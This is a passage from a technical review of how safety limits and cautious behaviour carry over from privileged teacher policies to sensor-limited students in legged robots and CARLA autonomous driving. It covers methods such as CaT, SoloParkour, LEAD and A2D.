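The term $e_t$ is the average probability that a perfect reasoner's best guess of the state is wrong at step $t$, and $\ell_t$ measures how far the student's beliefs are from the perfect reasoner's. More training can reduce only $\ell_t$. If the best guess is wrong once in 1,000 steps, the first sum alone reaches 1 after 500 steps, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

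A student can be safe even when the bound is empty, because many differences from the teacher are harmless, such as placing a foot two centimetres to the left on flat ground. The bounds also give the same number for every constraint, whether it concerns torque or falling, so experiments are needed to find out which constraints a student will keep.

### Constraints as Terminations

The teacher in the main experiment learned its limits through a method called Constraints as Terminations, or CaT. At each step of training, CaT computes a termination probability

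$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right),$$

where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the action exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess. All reward from that step onwards shrinks by a factor of $1-\delta$. The simulation itself continues, so the robot can still learn to get back within the limit.

For example, if the excess is 0.5 newton-metres, the recent maximum is 1.0 and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta$ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. After ten such steps in a row, it keeps 26%.

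Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for hard constraints, which covered knee and body collisions and the force on each foot. For soft constraints, including torque, they raised $p_i^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. This gradual increase was essential. When they made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing and earned zero reward, and a simpler rule that ended all future reward at any violation also failed. They suspect that early in training the robot always violates some constraint, so under such a rule it never receives a useful signal. On flat ground in simulation, CaT exceeded the torque limit on some joint 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an earlier constrained method, and it also earned more reward.

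The resulting policy needed a height map even on the real robot, Solo-12. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position on a known course, and a computer supplied the matching map. With this setup, the policy completed 79.4% of attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A robot outdoors has no motion-capture cameras, so the next step was a student that uses the robot's own cameras.

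### SoloParkour and its distilled rivals

In SoloParkour, Chane-Sane and colleagues used CaT to train a teacher in simulation on four kinds of terrain: steps, hurdles, gaps to leap over and floating blocks to crawl under. The teacher received joint measurements, a height map of the surrounding ground and the height of any block overhead. The student had joint measurements, 48-by-48-pixel depth images and a recurrent memory.

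The SoloParkour student learned by reinforcement learning instead of only imitating the teacher. The researchers recorded two million steps of the teacher's experience, and each training batch came half from this recording and half from the student's own attempts. CaT penalised constraint violations in both halves. During training, the network that judged the student's actions could use the terrain map, since the deployed robot does not need that network.

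They compared this student with three that learned by supervised training alone:

- A behaviour-cloning student learned the teacher's actions from the same two million steps.
- A DAgger student started from the behaviour-cloning student's weights.
- A reconstruction student learned to estimate the terrain map from its camera history and passed the estimate to the teacher's unchanged network.

On most levels, the SoloParkour student exceeded the torque limit at a front-leg joint less than 4% of the time and the limit on sideways body tilt less than 10% of the time. The teacher and the three supervised students had comparable rates. Imitation therefore preserved these limits about as well as explicit constraints did, even though the imitation loss had no term for them.

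However, the supervised students were much worse at crossing the terrain. The behaviour-cloning and DAgger students often jumped too weakly and missed the far edge of a gap, or ignored the gap and fell in. The reconstruction student struggled on the crawling and climbing courses, where obstacles hid part of the ground. The SoloParkour student did roughly as well as the teacher except on the gaps, where it was slightly worse.

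Another student was trained by reinforcement learning without the constraints. It completed more terrain than the SoloParkour student but broke the limits so much more often that Chane-Sane and colleagues considered it unsuitable for a real robot. Half of its training data came from a teacher that stayed within the limits, but these safe examples were not enough when the student was also optimising a reward that did not account for safety.

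On the real Solo-12, the SoloParkour student succeeded in 85% of climbs, 70% of leaps and all crawls. It stayed within its motor limits, but it had no battery constraint and probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which may have damaged them.

### What the violation counts leave out

Chane-Sane and colleagues counted violations only in runs where the robot crossed the whole level, to exclude extreme states such as a robot falling off the track or pushing endlessly against an obstacle. The published rate therefore covers only successful runs, and it can be far below the rate over all runs. Suppose a student crosses in 30 of 100 runs and exceeds its torque limit 3% of the time in those runs, but 20% of the time in the 70 runs where it falls or gets stuck. If all runs last equally long, the overall rate is about 15%, but the published rate would be 3%.

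Leaving out failed runs also makes the comparison between students uneven. The DAgger student crossed gaps of only two lengths, so its leaping results cover only its easiest leaps, while a stronger student's results include harder ones. A fall is also likely to break a constraint, because the robot's body or knees may hit the ground, which CaT treats as a hard constraint violation. Excluding failed runs removes these collisions from the results.

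The percentages also measure how often the robot exceeded a limit, but not by how much. At 50 decisions a second, a rate of 4% means two violations a second. These might do no harm if they are slight, but even one large violation could strip a gear.

### Limits the student can sense and hazards it can't

These results suggest that the student keeps the teacher's limits on quantities it senses, such as its own joint positions and torques, but loses safety that depends on terrain hidden from it. This distinction is an inference that Chane-Sane and colleagues do not draw, but the averaging result gives a reason to expect it.

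Solo-12's student outputs a target angle $q^*$ for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a torque:

$$\tau = 4\,(q^* - q) - 0.2\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle in radians and $\dot q$ its speed. The student measures both, so whether an action respects the torque limit depends only on the action and the student's own inputs. With the joint at rest and a limit of 3 newton-metres, any target within 0.75 radians of the current angle is allowed, whatever the ground ahead looks like.

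Suppose the teacher sets a target 0.6 radians away to leap over a gap and 0.2 radians away on flat ground, and the student can't tell which lies ahead. If gaps and flat ground are equally common, a student trained on squared error sets the target 0.4 radians away. The torque is 1.6 newton-metres, well within the limit, but the push is too weak for the leap. This matches the weak jumps in the experiment, although a weak jump can have other causes.

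This argument holds for any limit that restricts targets to an interval, because an average of numbers in an interval also lies in it. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities instead of the mean breaks the limit exactly as often as the teacher does in the same situations. But with a hidden gap, the set of safe actions depends on the hidden state, so an average of safe actions may be unsafe.

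The student can still break a sensed limit if it fits the teacher badly, its sensors are noisy, or it reaches situations that the teacher never labelled. The controller also recomputes the torque 10,000 times a second, so a foot that hits an unexpected edge can change the torque between two of the student's decisions. Body tilt is an intermediate case, because the student senses its present tilt but the next tilt depends on the ground. A run-time layer that clips the command can easily enforce a sensed limit separately from the student.

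The SoloParkour student had the same camera as the supervised students and crossed most of the gaps, so the images contained enough information to leap, and the supervised students failed to use it. Missing demonstrations probably don't explain the DAgger student's failure, since the teacher labelled its mistakes. It may have needed more training than the computing budget allowed, which was the same for all the methods that used the simulator. Or the teacher's way of leaping, planned from a perfect map, may not have been the best one for a robot with a camera, and reinforcement learning could find a different one.

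### Pushes that the student feels

Four later studies test the part of the distinction about hidden conditions. None of them compares torque violations between teacher and student, so the claim about sensed limits still rests on SoloParkour and the averaging argument.

In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to stay upright when something pushes or pulls it. The teacher's inputs included the exact external force and the body's height and velocity. The student received only the last 20 steps (0.4 seconds) of joint and body-rotation measurements and its own commands. Teacher and student each had one policy for normal walking and another for recovering balance. A learned safety estimate triggered the switch to recovery.

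In 40,000 simulated episodes, the robot failed if its body touched the ground or it fell over. With forces up to 300 newtons, the teacher withstood 99.78% of disturbances and the student 99.71%. Between 300 and 600 newtons, the teacher withstood 93.81% and the student 90.77%. Students trained without a teacher withstood only 70.21% and 21.19%.

The student lost little even though it could not sense the force directly, because a push soon changes the joint readings. A student can do without a sensor for a hidden quantity if it can infer that quantity in time. Stronger pushes leave less time, and under them the student failed about 50% more often than the teacher (9.2% against 6.2%). The student was trained on both imitation and the original reward, so it could learn responses of its own, and the small gap is not evidence that imitation alone would have done as well.

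### Obstacles that the student partly sees

Obstacles are a harder case because the robot can't feel them until it hits them. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer called RECAL to a humanoid controller that follows movement commands without any information about its surroundings. RECAL adjusts unsafe commands before they reach the controller.

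RECAL had two teachers, both with access to the simulator's exact obstacle geometry. One was a hand-designed safety filter for walking and carrying, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning to reach into shelves. A single student imitated both, using a point cloud from the robot's viewpoint and the positions of its limbs and any held object. Gadde and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare examples in which a teacher steered away from an obstacle.

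The table gives the percentage of episodes completed without an unintended collision.

| Task | Teacher, easy | Student, easy | Teacher, hard | Student, hard | No obstacle information, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, arms free | 99 | 95 | 96 | 91 | 32 |
| Walking, arms fixed | 93 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 33 |
| Carrying an object | 100 | 96 | 100 | 92 | 51 |
| Reaching into shelves | 99 | 95 | 87 | 81 | 45 |
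| Reaching with a held object | 95 | 90 | 81 | 72 | 39 |

The student kept most of the teachers' safety but did worse than they did on every task. The average gap across the five tasks grew from 3.8 percentage points on the easy setting to 5.4 on medium and 6.2 on hard. In the hard carrying task, the teacher never collided, while the student failed to finish cleanly in 8% of episodes.

Some of this difference may come from missing information, since the cameras cannot see some obstacles behind and above the robot. Gadde and colleagues do not report how many collisions involved unseen obstacles, but their other results show how much the network's design matters. They trained a second student on the same teacher's labels, using a network that summarised the whole scene instead of relating each limb to nearby points. In the hard walking task with free arms, this student succeeded in 65% of episodes,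 compared with 91% for RECAL. A third student, which divided the scene into a coarse grid, succeeded in 21%, less often than the controller with no obstacle information.

### Footholds and long runs

It is also hard to tell missing information from badly processed information when the hazard is under the robot's feet. In *SOLO*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) studied humanoids that cross single obstacles in short trials but become fragile on long walks. They attribute this partly to networks that rebuild the terrain from camera images, which tend to blur sharp edges, and partly to ordinary imitation, which compares the student with the teacher at each time step without considering where an action leads.

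Sun and colleagues gave their teacher a clean height map and the robot's true velocity. The student first learned to imitate the teacher using the same height map, then switched to a map estimated from depth images and joint measurements. The researchers compared three networks for making this estimate, keeping the teacher, training budget and imitation method fixed. Their own network looks up evidence for each map cell separately, while the two earlier designs compress the whole scene first.

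On the hardest stepping stones, 20 centimetres wide with 30-centimetre gaps, the student with the new network succeeded in 96 of 100 simulated runs, while the students with the two earlier designs succeeded in 3 and 0. The average height error on these stones was 5.9 centimetres for the new network and 14.8 and 12.8 for the earlier designs. Over all terrains, mean success was 97.5% for the new network and about 75% for the earlier designs.

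All three students had the same camera, so the earlier networks failed on the stones because they had discarded information the camera provided. Sun and colleagues do not report the teacher's success rate, so it is unclear how much even the best student lost.

To address the second cause, they penalized the student's reward by how much it disagreed with the teacher in the next state. An action that leads to situations where the student copies the teacher badly therefore lowers the student's reward immediately. In a smaller comparison over three training runs, this raised success on the hardest stepping stones from 72.7% to 79.4%.

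A robot that usually clears a single obstacle can still be likely to fail on a long route. If it clears each obstacle 96% of the time, independently of the others, it clears 20 in a row only 44% of the time. The simulated tests ended after five metres. The real humanoid walked 1.5 kilometres outdoors without a fall or a reset, but that was a single run, and no other student was tested for comparison.

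*LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) comes closest to changing only the terrain information between teacher and student. Its four-legged robot walks along a beam as narrow as 8 centimetres while carrying an unknown weight on one side. Teacher and student use the same networks, frozen before distillation, to infer the effect of the weight from joint and body measurements. The teacher receives a height map of the beam. The student, which learns by DAgger, instead has a forward-facing depth camera and a memory for ground that has passed out of view.

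On the 8-centimetre beam, the teacher succeeded in 95.3% of simulated trials with an 8-kilogram load, while the student succeeded in 63% with only 6 kilograms. Both used the same networks to sense the weight, so the drop must come from replacing the height map or from the imitation that followed. Training a student in the same way but with the height map as input would separate the two explanations. On a 10-centimetre beam, the student succeeded in about 90% of trials even with 8 kilograms, so the loss was concentrated where a small error in foot placement is enough to cause a fall.

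Ren and colleagues also distilled a teacher that had no explicit estimate of how the weight changed the robot's mass and balance. This teacher was nearly as good as the one with the estimate, succeeding in 91.7% of trials on the narrow beam with 8 kilograms, but its student succeeded in only 23% of trials with 6 kilograms. The two students' success rates differed by 40 percentage points, although their teachers' differed by less than 4.

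## Autonomous driving: experts that react to what the student cannot see

Driving allows a more direct test of hidden information than walking, because the teacher, which driving researchers call the expert, is often a hand-written program. Researchers can remove one of its inputs or change a braking rule, record it driving again, and train the same student on the new recording. When Nguyen and colleagues did this in CARLA, the student drove much better, although the expert scored no higher than before.

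### How a rule-based expert drives

Nguyen and colleagues started from PDM-Lite, an open-source expert that can handle all 38 types of traffic situation in version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition. At every moment it goes through six steps, which Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*:

1. Plan a dense path along the lanes, shifted sideways where the car has to leave its lane.
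2. Forecast where other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming that they keep steering, accelerating or braking as they are now.
3. Choose the road user to keep a distance from, and compute a target speed that does so.
4. Simulate the car's own movement at that speed.
5. Check whether the car's bounding box, a box that just encloses it, would overlap another vehicle's. If so, set the target speed to zero.
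6. Convert the path and the target speed into steering, throttle and brake.

PDM-Lite gets the exact bounding box, speed and acceleration of every road user within 96 metres from the simulator, including those hidden from view. It therefore has little need for a safety margin. It can keep driving until its forecast shows a collision, then brake close to the last safe moment.

The student was TFv5, a network that receives one wide front-camera image, readings from a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), and a target point, which is a coordinate farther along the route. It learned to predict a path and a target speed from these inputs by behaviour cloning.

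### What the driving score measures

The main results come from closed-loop tests, in which the student drives and its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. In an open-loop test, the student only predicts a path for a recorded situation, and researchers compare that path with the one the recorded driver took. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that such comparisons often miss collisions, broken rules and failures to recover from a mistake.

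CARLA's driving score for a route is

$$\text{DS} = \text{RC} \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where RC is the percentage of the route completed and $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The factor $p_j$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for ignoring a stop sign, as Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues set out in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*.

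The score combines safety and progress, so a car that reaches its destination after running over one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives faultlessly but gets stuck halfway. On long routes, a car can even score higher by stopping early. If it hits another vehicle every kilometre, it scores 0.6 for completing a 10-kilometre route but 7.2 for stopping after two kilometres. Competitors noticed this, and in March 2025 the organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one. Nguyen and colleagues used the older formula but did not stop early.

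### Braking for a fire truck that is still out of view

Nguyen and colleagues use the term visibility asymmetry for an expert that reacts to something outside the student's view. In an example from an earlier draft, PDM-Lite stops for a fire truck before the truck comes into view, so the recording shows a car braking on what looks like an open road. As with the pedestrian behind the van, the student can only average over scenes that look alike or link the braking to something irrelevant in the picture. It may later stop for no reason or drive into the path of a fire truck.

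Zimmerlin and colleagues describe an accident in which the student lacked information that the expert had, and probably lacked relevant demonstrations as a result. The student turned at a junction at night and hit a pedestrian who was barely visible until the headlights reached them, a couple of frames before the collision. The expert, PDM-Lite, would have braked earlier, while the pedestrian was still in the dark. Its recordings would therefore rarely show a car driving fast towards a pedestrian in its headlights, and the student had not learned to brake in that situation. DAgger could add demonstrations of the emergency stop, but it could not teach the student to brake as early as PDM-Lite.

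By default, the expert, PDM-Lite, slowed down for a pedestrian who was about to step into its path, even if a parked vehicle still hid them. Zimmerlin and colleagues made a small change to its settings so that it braked later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then in plain view. Students trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change. The students probably improved because the pedestrian now appeared directly in front of the car whenever the expert braked, which gave them a clear signal to learn from.

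### Margins that are safe only with exact speeds

An expert can be hard to copy even when the student can see everything it reacts to. The expert has exact speeds and accelerations, while the student has to estimate them, a difference Nguyen and colleagues call uncertainty asymmetry.

Suppose the expert is about to turn across an oncoming lane and needs two seconds to clear it. An approaching car is 30 metres away. At 50 km/h the car will arrive in 2.16 seconds, so the expert turns and is clear with 0.16 seconds to spare. At 60 km/h it would arrive in 1.8 seconds, so the expert waits. Both decisions are safe. A student that can't tell 50 km/h from 60 km/h receives the same input in both cases, and the recordings it learns from show the expert sometimes turning and sometimes waiting. If the student turns in front of the faster car, they collide.

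To be safe, a student that doesn't know the other car's exact speed must wait for a gap of at least 33.3 metres, the distance the faster car covers in two seconds. The expert doesn't demonstrate this rule, because it knows the speed and can safely take any gap above 27.8 metres when the other car is doing 50 km/h. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues show a similar problem with pedestrians. A student that learned from an expert with minimal margins braked too late in clear weather and hit a pedestrian.

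The form of a student's output partly determines how it handles such mixed examples. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) studied TransFuser, a predecessor of TFv5, whose expert always aimed for one of four speeds: 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. The student predicted waypoints at fixed time intervals, which implied speeds across the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. Where the expert's speed was uncertain, the student had learned to blend the possible speeds. For example, it slowed down at a green light because the light might turn red.

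This averaging prevented collisions. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version that gave each of the four speeds a probability. When it drove at the most likely speed, it hit 1.25 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.70 for the waypoint version. Driving at the probability-weighted mean speed lowered the rate to 0.83. But as in the van example, the mean gives little protection against a rare hazard.

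Some failures to brake come from rare training examples and loss weighting, not from hidden information. In *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Zimmerlin (2024) notes that the most important frames in the new traffic situations are a tiny fraction of the data. The training method he inherited made this worse by giving common speeds less weight in the loss. Standing still, the most common, had a weight of 0.29, while some high speeds had weights above 4. Many of the down-weighted frames showed a car waiting at a red light, but others showed it stopping for a pedestrian. Removing the weights raised the driving score on a set of short routes from 82 to 85.

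### A target point instead of a route

Intent asymmetry means that the expert is given more information than the student about where the car is going. The expert, PDM-Lite, has the whole path, with a point every 10 centimetres. The student, TFv5, has one target point between 7.5 and 200 metres away, which may not show whether the car needs to change lanes on the way. Because the expert always drives through the target points, the student can learn the shortcut of steering straight at the next one.

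Jaeger and colleagues had already found this habit in TransFuser and shown that it was useful. A version given only commands such as "turn right" strayed from the route 0.86 times per kilometre and completed 56% of the distance. With target points instead, the student never strayed and completed 84%. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, it headed for the next target point, which lay in the middle of a lane, and got back on course. But if the point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner and entered the opposite lane.

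TFv5 still had the problem. When the target point was far away, or behind the car in a roundabout, the predicted path broke down completely. The car also steered hard towards a target point in the next lane, regardless of traffic. Both failures occurred in clear weather on open roads with few other cars, so Nguyen and colleagues attributed them to the student's design and inputs, not the expert.

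They therefore left the expert's route unchanged and gave the student more information. The redesigned student, TFv6, receives the previous, current and next target points and processes them together with the rest of the scene. TFv5 had fed the target point into a small recurrent layer near the end of the network, after most of the scene processing, where it could easily dominate the steering.

### How Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert

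For a time, better experts produced better students, so researchers built experts to score as highly as possible. Nguyen and colleagues instead modified PDM-Lite to be easier to copy and called the result LEAD. It still receives boxes from the simulator, but only for road users that the student's sensors can detect, which they check by counting how many pixels of each are visible to the camera. LEAD responds only to traffic lights in the camera's view, and it stops farther back from lights mounted high above the road to keep them in view. Its top speed is the lower of the posted limit and the second-highest speed among nearby road users, because the student can judge the flow of traffic but often can't see a sign.

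Other changes make LEAD less dependent on exact forecasts:

- It stops for a moving pedestrian once enough of them is visible, without waiting for a predicted collision.
- It stops completely for an emergency vehicle that the sensors clearly detect, and sets off again only when the danger has passed.
- It slows down in darkness, rain and fog, at junctions where the view is blocked, and along rows of parked cars.
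- When turning across traffic, it doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles' boxes.

Slowing down beside parked cars is the precaution missing from the van example, and the student can copy it. The effect is modest, since all the reductions together lower the target speed by at most 1.75 metres per second, from 30 to 23.7 km/h. That shortens the braking distance by about 38%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

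The doubled boxes help but don't remove the dependence on exact speeds. A car 4.5 metres long gets a box whose front is 2.25 metres closer, so in the turning example LEAD would need a gap above 30 metres to turn in front of the 50 km/h car, while PDM-Lite needed 27.8. Gaps of up to 33.3 metres are still dangerous for a student that mistakes 60 km/h for 50, so the dangerous range shrinks from 5.5 metres to about 3.3.

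### The controlled test

Nguyen and colleagues trained TFv5 once on PDM-Lite's recordings and once on LEAD's, keeping the network, map coverage and amount of data the same. They then added the two changes to the student one at a time. They tested each version on Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about two kilometres) and Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 metres).

| Student | Longest6 v2 score | Bench2Drive score |
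|---|---|---|
| TFv5, trained on PDM-Lite | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| TFv5, trained on LEAD | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| The same, without the recurrent layer | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| The same, with three target points (TFv6) | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

The two experts, PDM-Lite and LEAD, both scored 73 on Longest6 v2. On Bench2Drive, PDM-Lite scored 97.0 and LEAD scored 96.8. The student's gain therefore did not come from a higher-scoring expert.

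On Longest6 v2, most of the gain from the changes to the student came from removing the recurrent layer. The extra target points raised the score by only 1.4 there, which is within the noise, though they raised it by 2 on Bench2Drive. Much of the student's apparent lack of route information was poor use of the information it already had.

The earlier draft gives infraction rates on Longest6 v2, shown here per 100 kilometres.

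| Infraction | TFv5, PDM-Lite | TFv5, LEAD | TFv6, LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 137 | 65 | 42 |
| Collision with a static object | 46 | 33 | 1 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Red light | 58 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop sign | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Driving outside the lane | 46 | 24 | 12 |
| Car blocked | 27 | 24 | 1 |
| Route deviation | 16 | 10 | 33 |

Restricting the expert halved the student's collisions with vehicles and cut red-light violations by more than 90%. The student's driving score rose entirely because it incurred fewer penalties. On average, it completed 63% of each route, down from 71%, but this varied so much between runs that the fall may be due to chance.

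The pedestrian figures are based on very few collisions. One pass over all the routes covers about 50 kilometres at these completion rates, so a rate of 5 collisions per 100 kilometres means two or three per pass. The zero for TFv6 is encouraging, but 50 or even 150 kilometres without hitting a pedestrian is weak evidence that a car is safe.

Route deviations more than tripled when TFv6 replaced the earlier student. TFv6 no longer steers straight for the target point, a shortcut that used to bring the car back after a mistake. The expert's recordings lack demonstrations of recovery, and the old bias had masked this. Nguyen and colleagues suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as a remedy.

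### How much of the gain comes from hidden information

The test shows that changing only the expert can make a student safer. It is weaker evidence that hidden information was the cause, because LEAD also drives more cautiously. The supplement lists a maximum speed of 25 km/h in urban junctions, down from 64, and an overtaking speed of 40 km/h, down from 50. The minimum distance to bicycles rises from one metre to six. A student that copies a slower expert has more time to react, even to things it could always see.

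LEAD's own results are some evidence of the same thing. Its driving score matches PDM-Lite's, but it completes 93% of the Longest6 v2 distance, compared with 100% for PDM-Lite, and finishes 96.6% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3%. LEAD appears to be a somewhat more careful driver, and some of that care may have passed directly to the student.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of visibility from that of uncertainty. The draft attributes the rise from 22.51 to 34.05 to better alignment of visibility alone, while the published paper attributes it to changes in both. Two more experts would help separate the effects: one that drives as slowly as LEAD but still reacts to hidden road users, and one that ignores hidden road users but otherwise drives like PDM-Lite.

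### Why the two benchmarks differ so much

Restricting the expert raised the score by 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 and 1.4 on Bench2Drive. Much of the difference arises because both benchmarks multiply penalties along a route, and their routes differ in length. Suppose collisions with vehicles happen at random at the rates in the table, nothing else goes wrong and the car always reaches its destination. Cutting collisions from 137 to 65 per 100 kilometres would then raise the expected score from 33 to 59 on a two-kilometre route and from 92 to 96 on a 150-metre route.

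The student also had less room to improve on Bench2Drive, where it was already within 14 points of its expert, compared with 50 on Longest6 v2. But it closed a smaller share of that gap too, about 10% compared with 23%. Bench2Drive's short routes include more than 40 types of traffic situation and Longest6 v2's long routes only six, so the changes to the expert may have mattered in fewer of Bench2Drive's situations.

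The results also depend on chance, because training the same network twice can produce quite different drivers. Studies in this area usually train three times with different random seeds. Jaeger and colleagues did so, tested each student three times, and still found standard deviations of up to 9 points. If the spreads in the table of scores are standard deviations over three training runs, the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 21 points on Longest6 v2 and roughly 0.4 to 2.4 on Bench2Drive. The supplement gives a larger spread for the LEAD-trained student on Longest6 v2, 3.52 instead of 1.50, but this hardly changes the interval. Both gains are probably real, but the size of the larger one is very uncertain. More seeds would narrow these intervals but would not show whether the result holds for another expert or simulator.

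### The remaining gap, new towns and real roads

Nguyen and colleagues then trained TFv6 on 73 hours of more varied driving instead of 40, and gave it a larger network, three cameras, LiDAR and radar. It scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive. Its Bench2Drive score was within two points of the expert's, but it finished only 86.8% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert.

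On the Bench2Drive routes that test giving way, TFv5 and TFv6 both succeeded 40% of the time, so the improvements made no difference. PDM-Lite succeeded 90% of the time. Missing information may partly explain the students' low score. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that their student could not yield to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, because it had no rear camera and LiDAR cannot distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles. TFv6's three cameras do not cover the rear either. Nguyen and colleagues also built versions with six cameras covering all directions, and a give-way result for one of those would test this explanation.

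The student's performance drops far more in a new town. Routes in Town13 average 12.4 kilometres, with about 100 traffic situations each. The ordinary driving score is misleading on routes this long, so researchers use a version that adjusts the penalties for distance. TFv6 scored 14.65 when its training data included Town13 and 4.04 when it did not, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. The student had the same sensors both times, so its drop comes from missing demonstrations, not from hidden information.

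There is little evidence from real roads. Adding LEAD's simulated images to the training data improved results on three benchmarks built from real recordings. The score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on the harder NAVSIM v2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on a Waymo benchmark that uses human ratings of driving. But Nguyen and colleagues used only these images' labels for objects and road layout, not the expert's driving. The gains therefore show that simulated images can help a student perceive real streets, but not whether a restricted expert teaches safer driving there. The benchmarks also do not make the student deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, although NAVSIM v2 approximates this by starting some scenes from a slightly altered position.

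Visibility asymmetry should be a smaller problem with recordings of human drivers, since a person can't see through a parked van either. But a person may still see farther than the student's cameras, or judge another car's speed better. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrations, with experts that are trained networks, or on real roads.

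## Training methods that make a teacher's safe behaviour learnable

LEAD made a driving expert easier to copy by manually identifying what the student's sensors would miss. Several training methods are designed to do this automatically. Some change the teacher while it trains, and others let the student learn from reward as well as from the teacher. Another approach leaves the teacher unchanged and builds safety limits into the deployed system.

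### Updating the teacher for the student's reward

A2D, short for adaptive asymmetric DAgger, trains the teacher and the student together from scratch. Warrington and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. A mixture of the two policies acts in the simulator. The student's share grows quickly, until it acts alone.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher, using the rewards from these runs.
3. The student trains to imitate the updated teacher, as in DAgger.

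Once the student acts alone, the teacher's update follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\; Q^{\pi}(a, o)\; \nabla \log \mu(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $Q^{\pi}(a,o)$ is the average reward that follows action $a$ at observation $o$ if the student keeps acting. The fraction corrects for the fact that the student chose the action, not the teacher. The update makes the teacher favour actions that work out well for the student.

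$Q^{\pi}$ depends on the observation and not on the hidden state. Suppose that the penalty is 100 points for hitting the pedestrian behind the van and 1 point for passing slowly. An ordinary teacher drives fast whenever no one is there, because it then receives no penalty. In A2D, the average penalty for driving fast past the van is 10 points, since a pedestrian is there on 1 pass in 10. The teacher therefore learns to slow down beside every van, even when its own inputs show that no one is there, and the student can copy that.

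With exact updates and flexible enough networks, A2D converges to the best policy available to the student. In practice, Warrington and colleagues estimate the average reward from individual runs, which can bias the update. They consider the bias small in most environments.

The teacher gives up whatever it gained from its extra information. In Frozen Lake, for example, a teacher whose student can match it exactly earns 4 instead of 10.66.

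The driving test used the scene described earlier, in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. Warrington and colleagues trained each method ten times and plotted collisions separately from reward and progress along the route. This matters because a car can avoid collisions by not moving. Unlike the student that imitated a fixed expert, the A2D student rarely hit the child, and it still completed most of the route. A student trained on camera images by reinforcement learning alone had many collisions and made little progress.

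A2D learned more slowly than plain imitation because it also has to train the teacher by reinforcement learning. Training would probably take even longer if hazards were rarer. If a child appeared in one trial in 1,000, estimating the average penalty for driving fast would take thousands of simulated trials. A2D also needs a teacher that it can retrain, so Weihs and colleagues rule it out for their own tasks, where the teachers are fixed.

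### Penalising a teacher that the student cannot match

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, let the teacher collect its own experience but subtract a penalty from its reward:

$$r' = r - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is a network that stands in for the student. It predicts what the student would do from the teacher's inputs, so the simulator does not have to render a camera image at every step. In a robot-arm task, only 128 of the 4,096 parallel simulations rendered images.

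The penalty steers the teacher away from situations in which the student would act differently. A second term in the training loss pulls the teacher's actions directly towards the student's. The teacher and the student also share the last layer of their networks, which turns internal features into actions.

The simplest test was a maze in which only the teacher could tell the path from lava. An ordinary teacher took the path through the maze, but its student could not follow that path. The penalised teacher took a longer route around the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

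The results were less clear for a simulated drone flying among four pillars. The teacher received the pillars' positions, and the student received a camera image. The student succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 8% for a DAgger student. A student trained with the same shared layer but without the penalty terms succeeded in 38%, so most of the improvement over DAgger did not come from changing the teacher. With only three training runs per method, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

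The penalty terms changed the teacher's behaviour as intended. With them, the camera pointed an average of 32 degrees away from the direction of flight, compared with 63 degrees without them, and more pillars came into view. In the task of opening a drawer with a robot arm, the teacher learned to keep its arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle. The penalty terms raised the student's success rate in that task from 61% to 88%.

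The penalty barely reduced the teachers' success rates in these two tasks. All the drone teachers succeeded in more than 98% of flights, and all the drawer teachers succeeded in every attempt. But a drone student that fails in over half its flights is still far from safe, and Messikommer and colleagues do not report collisions separately from success.

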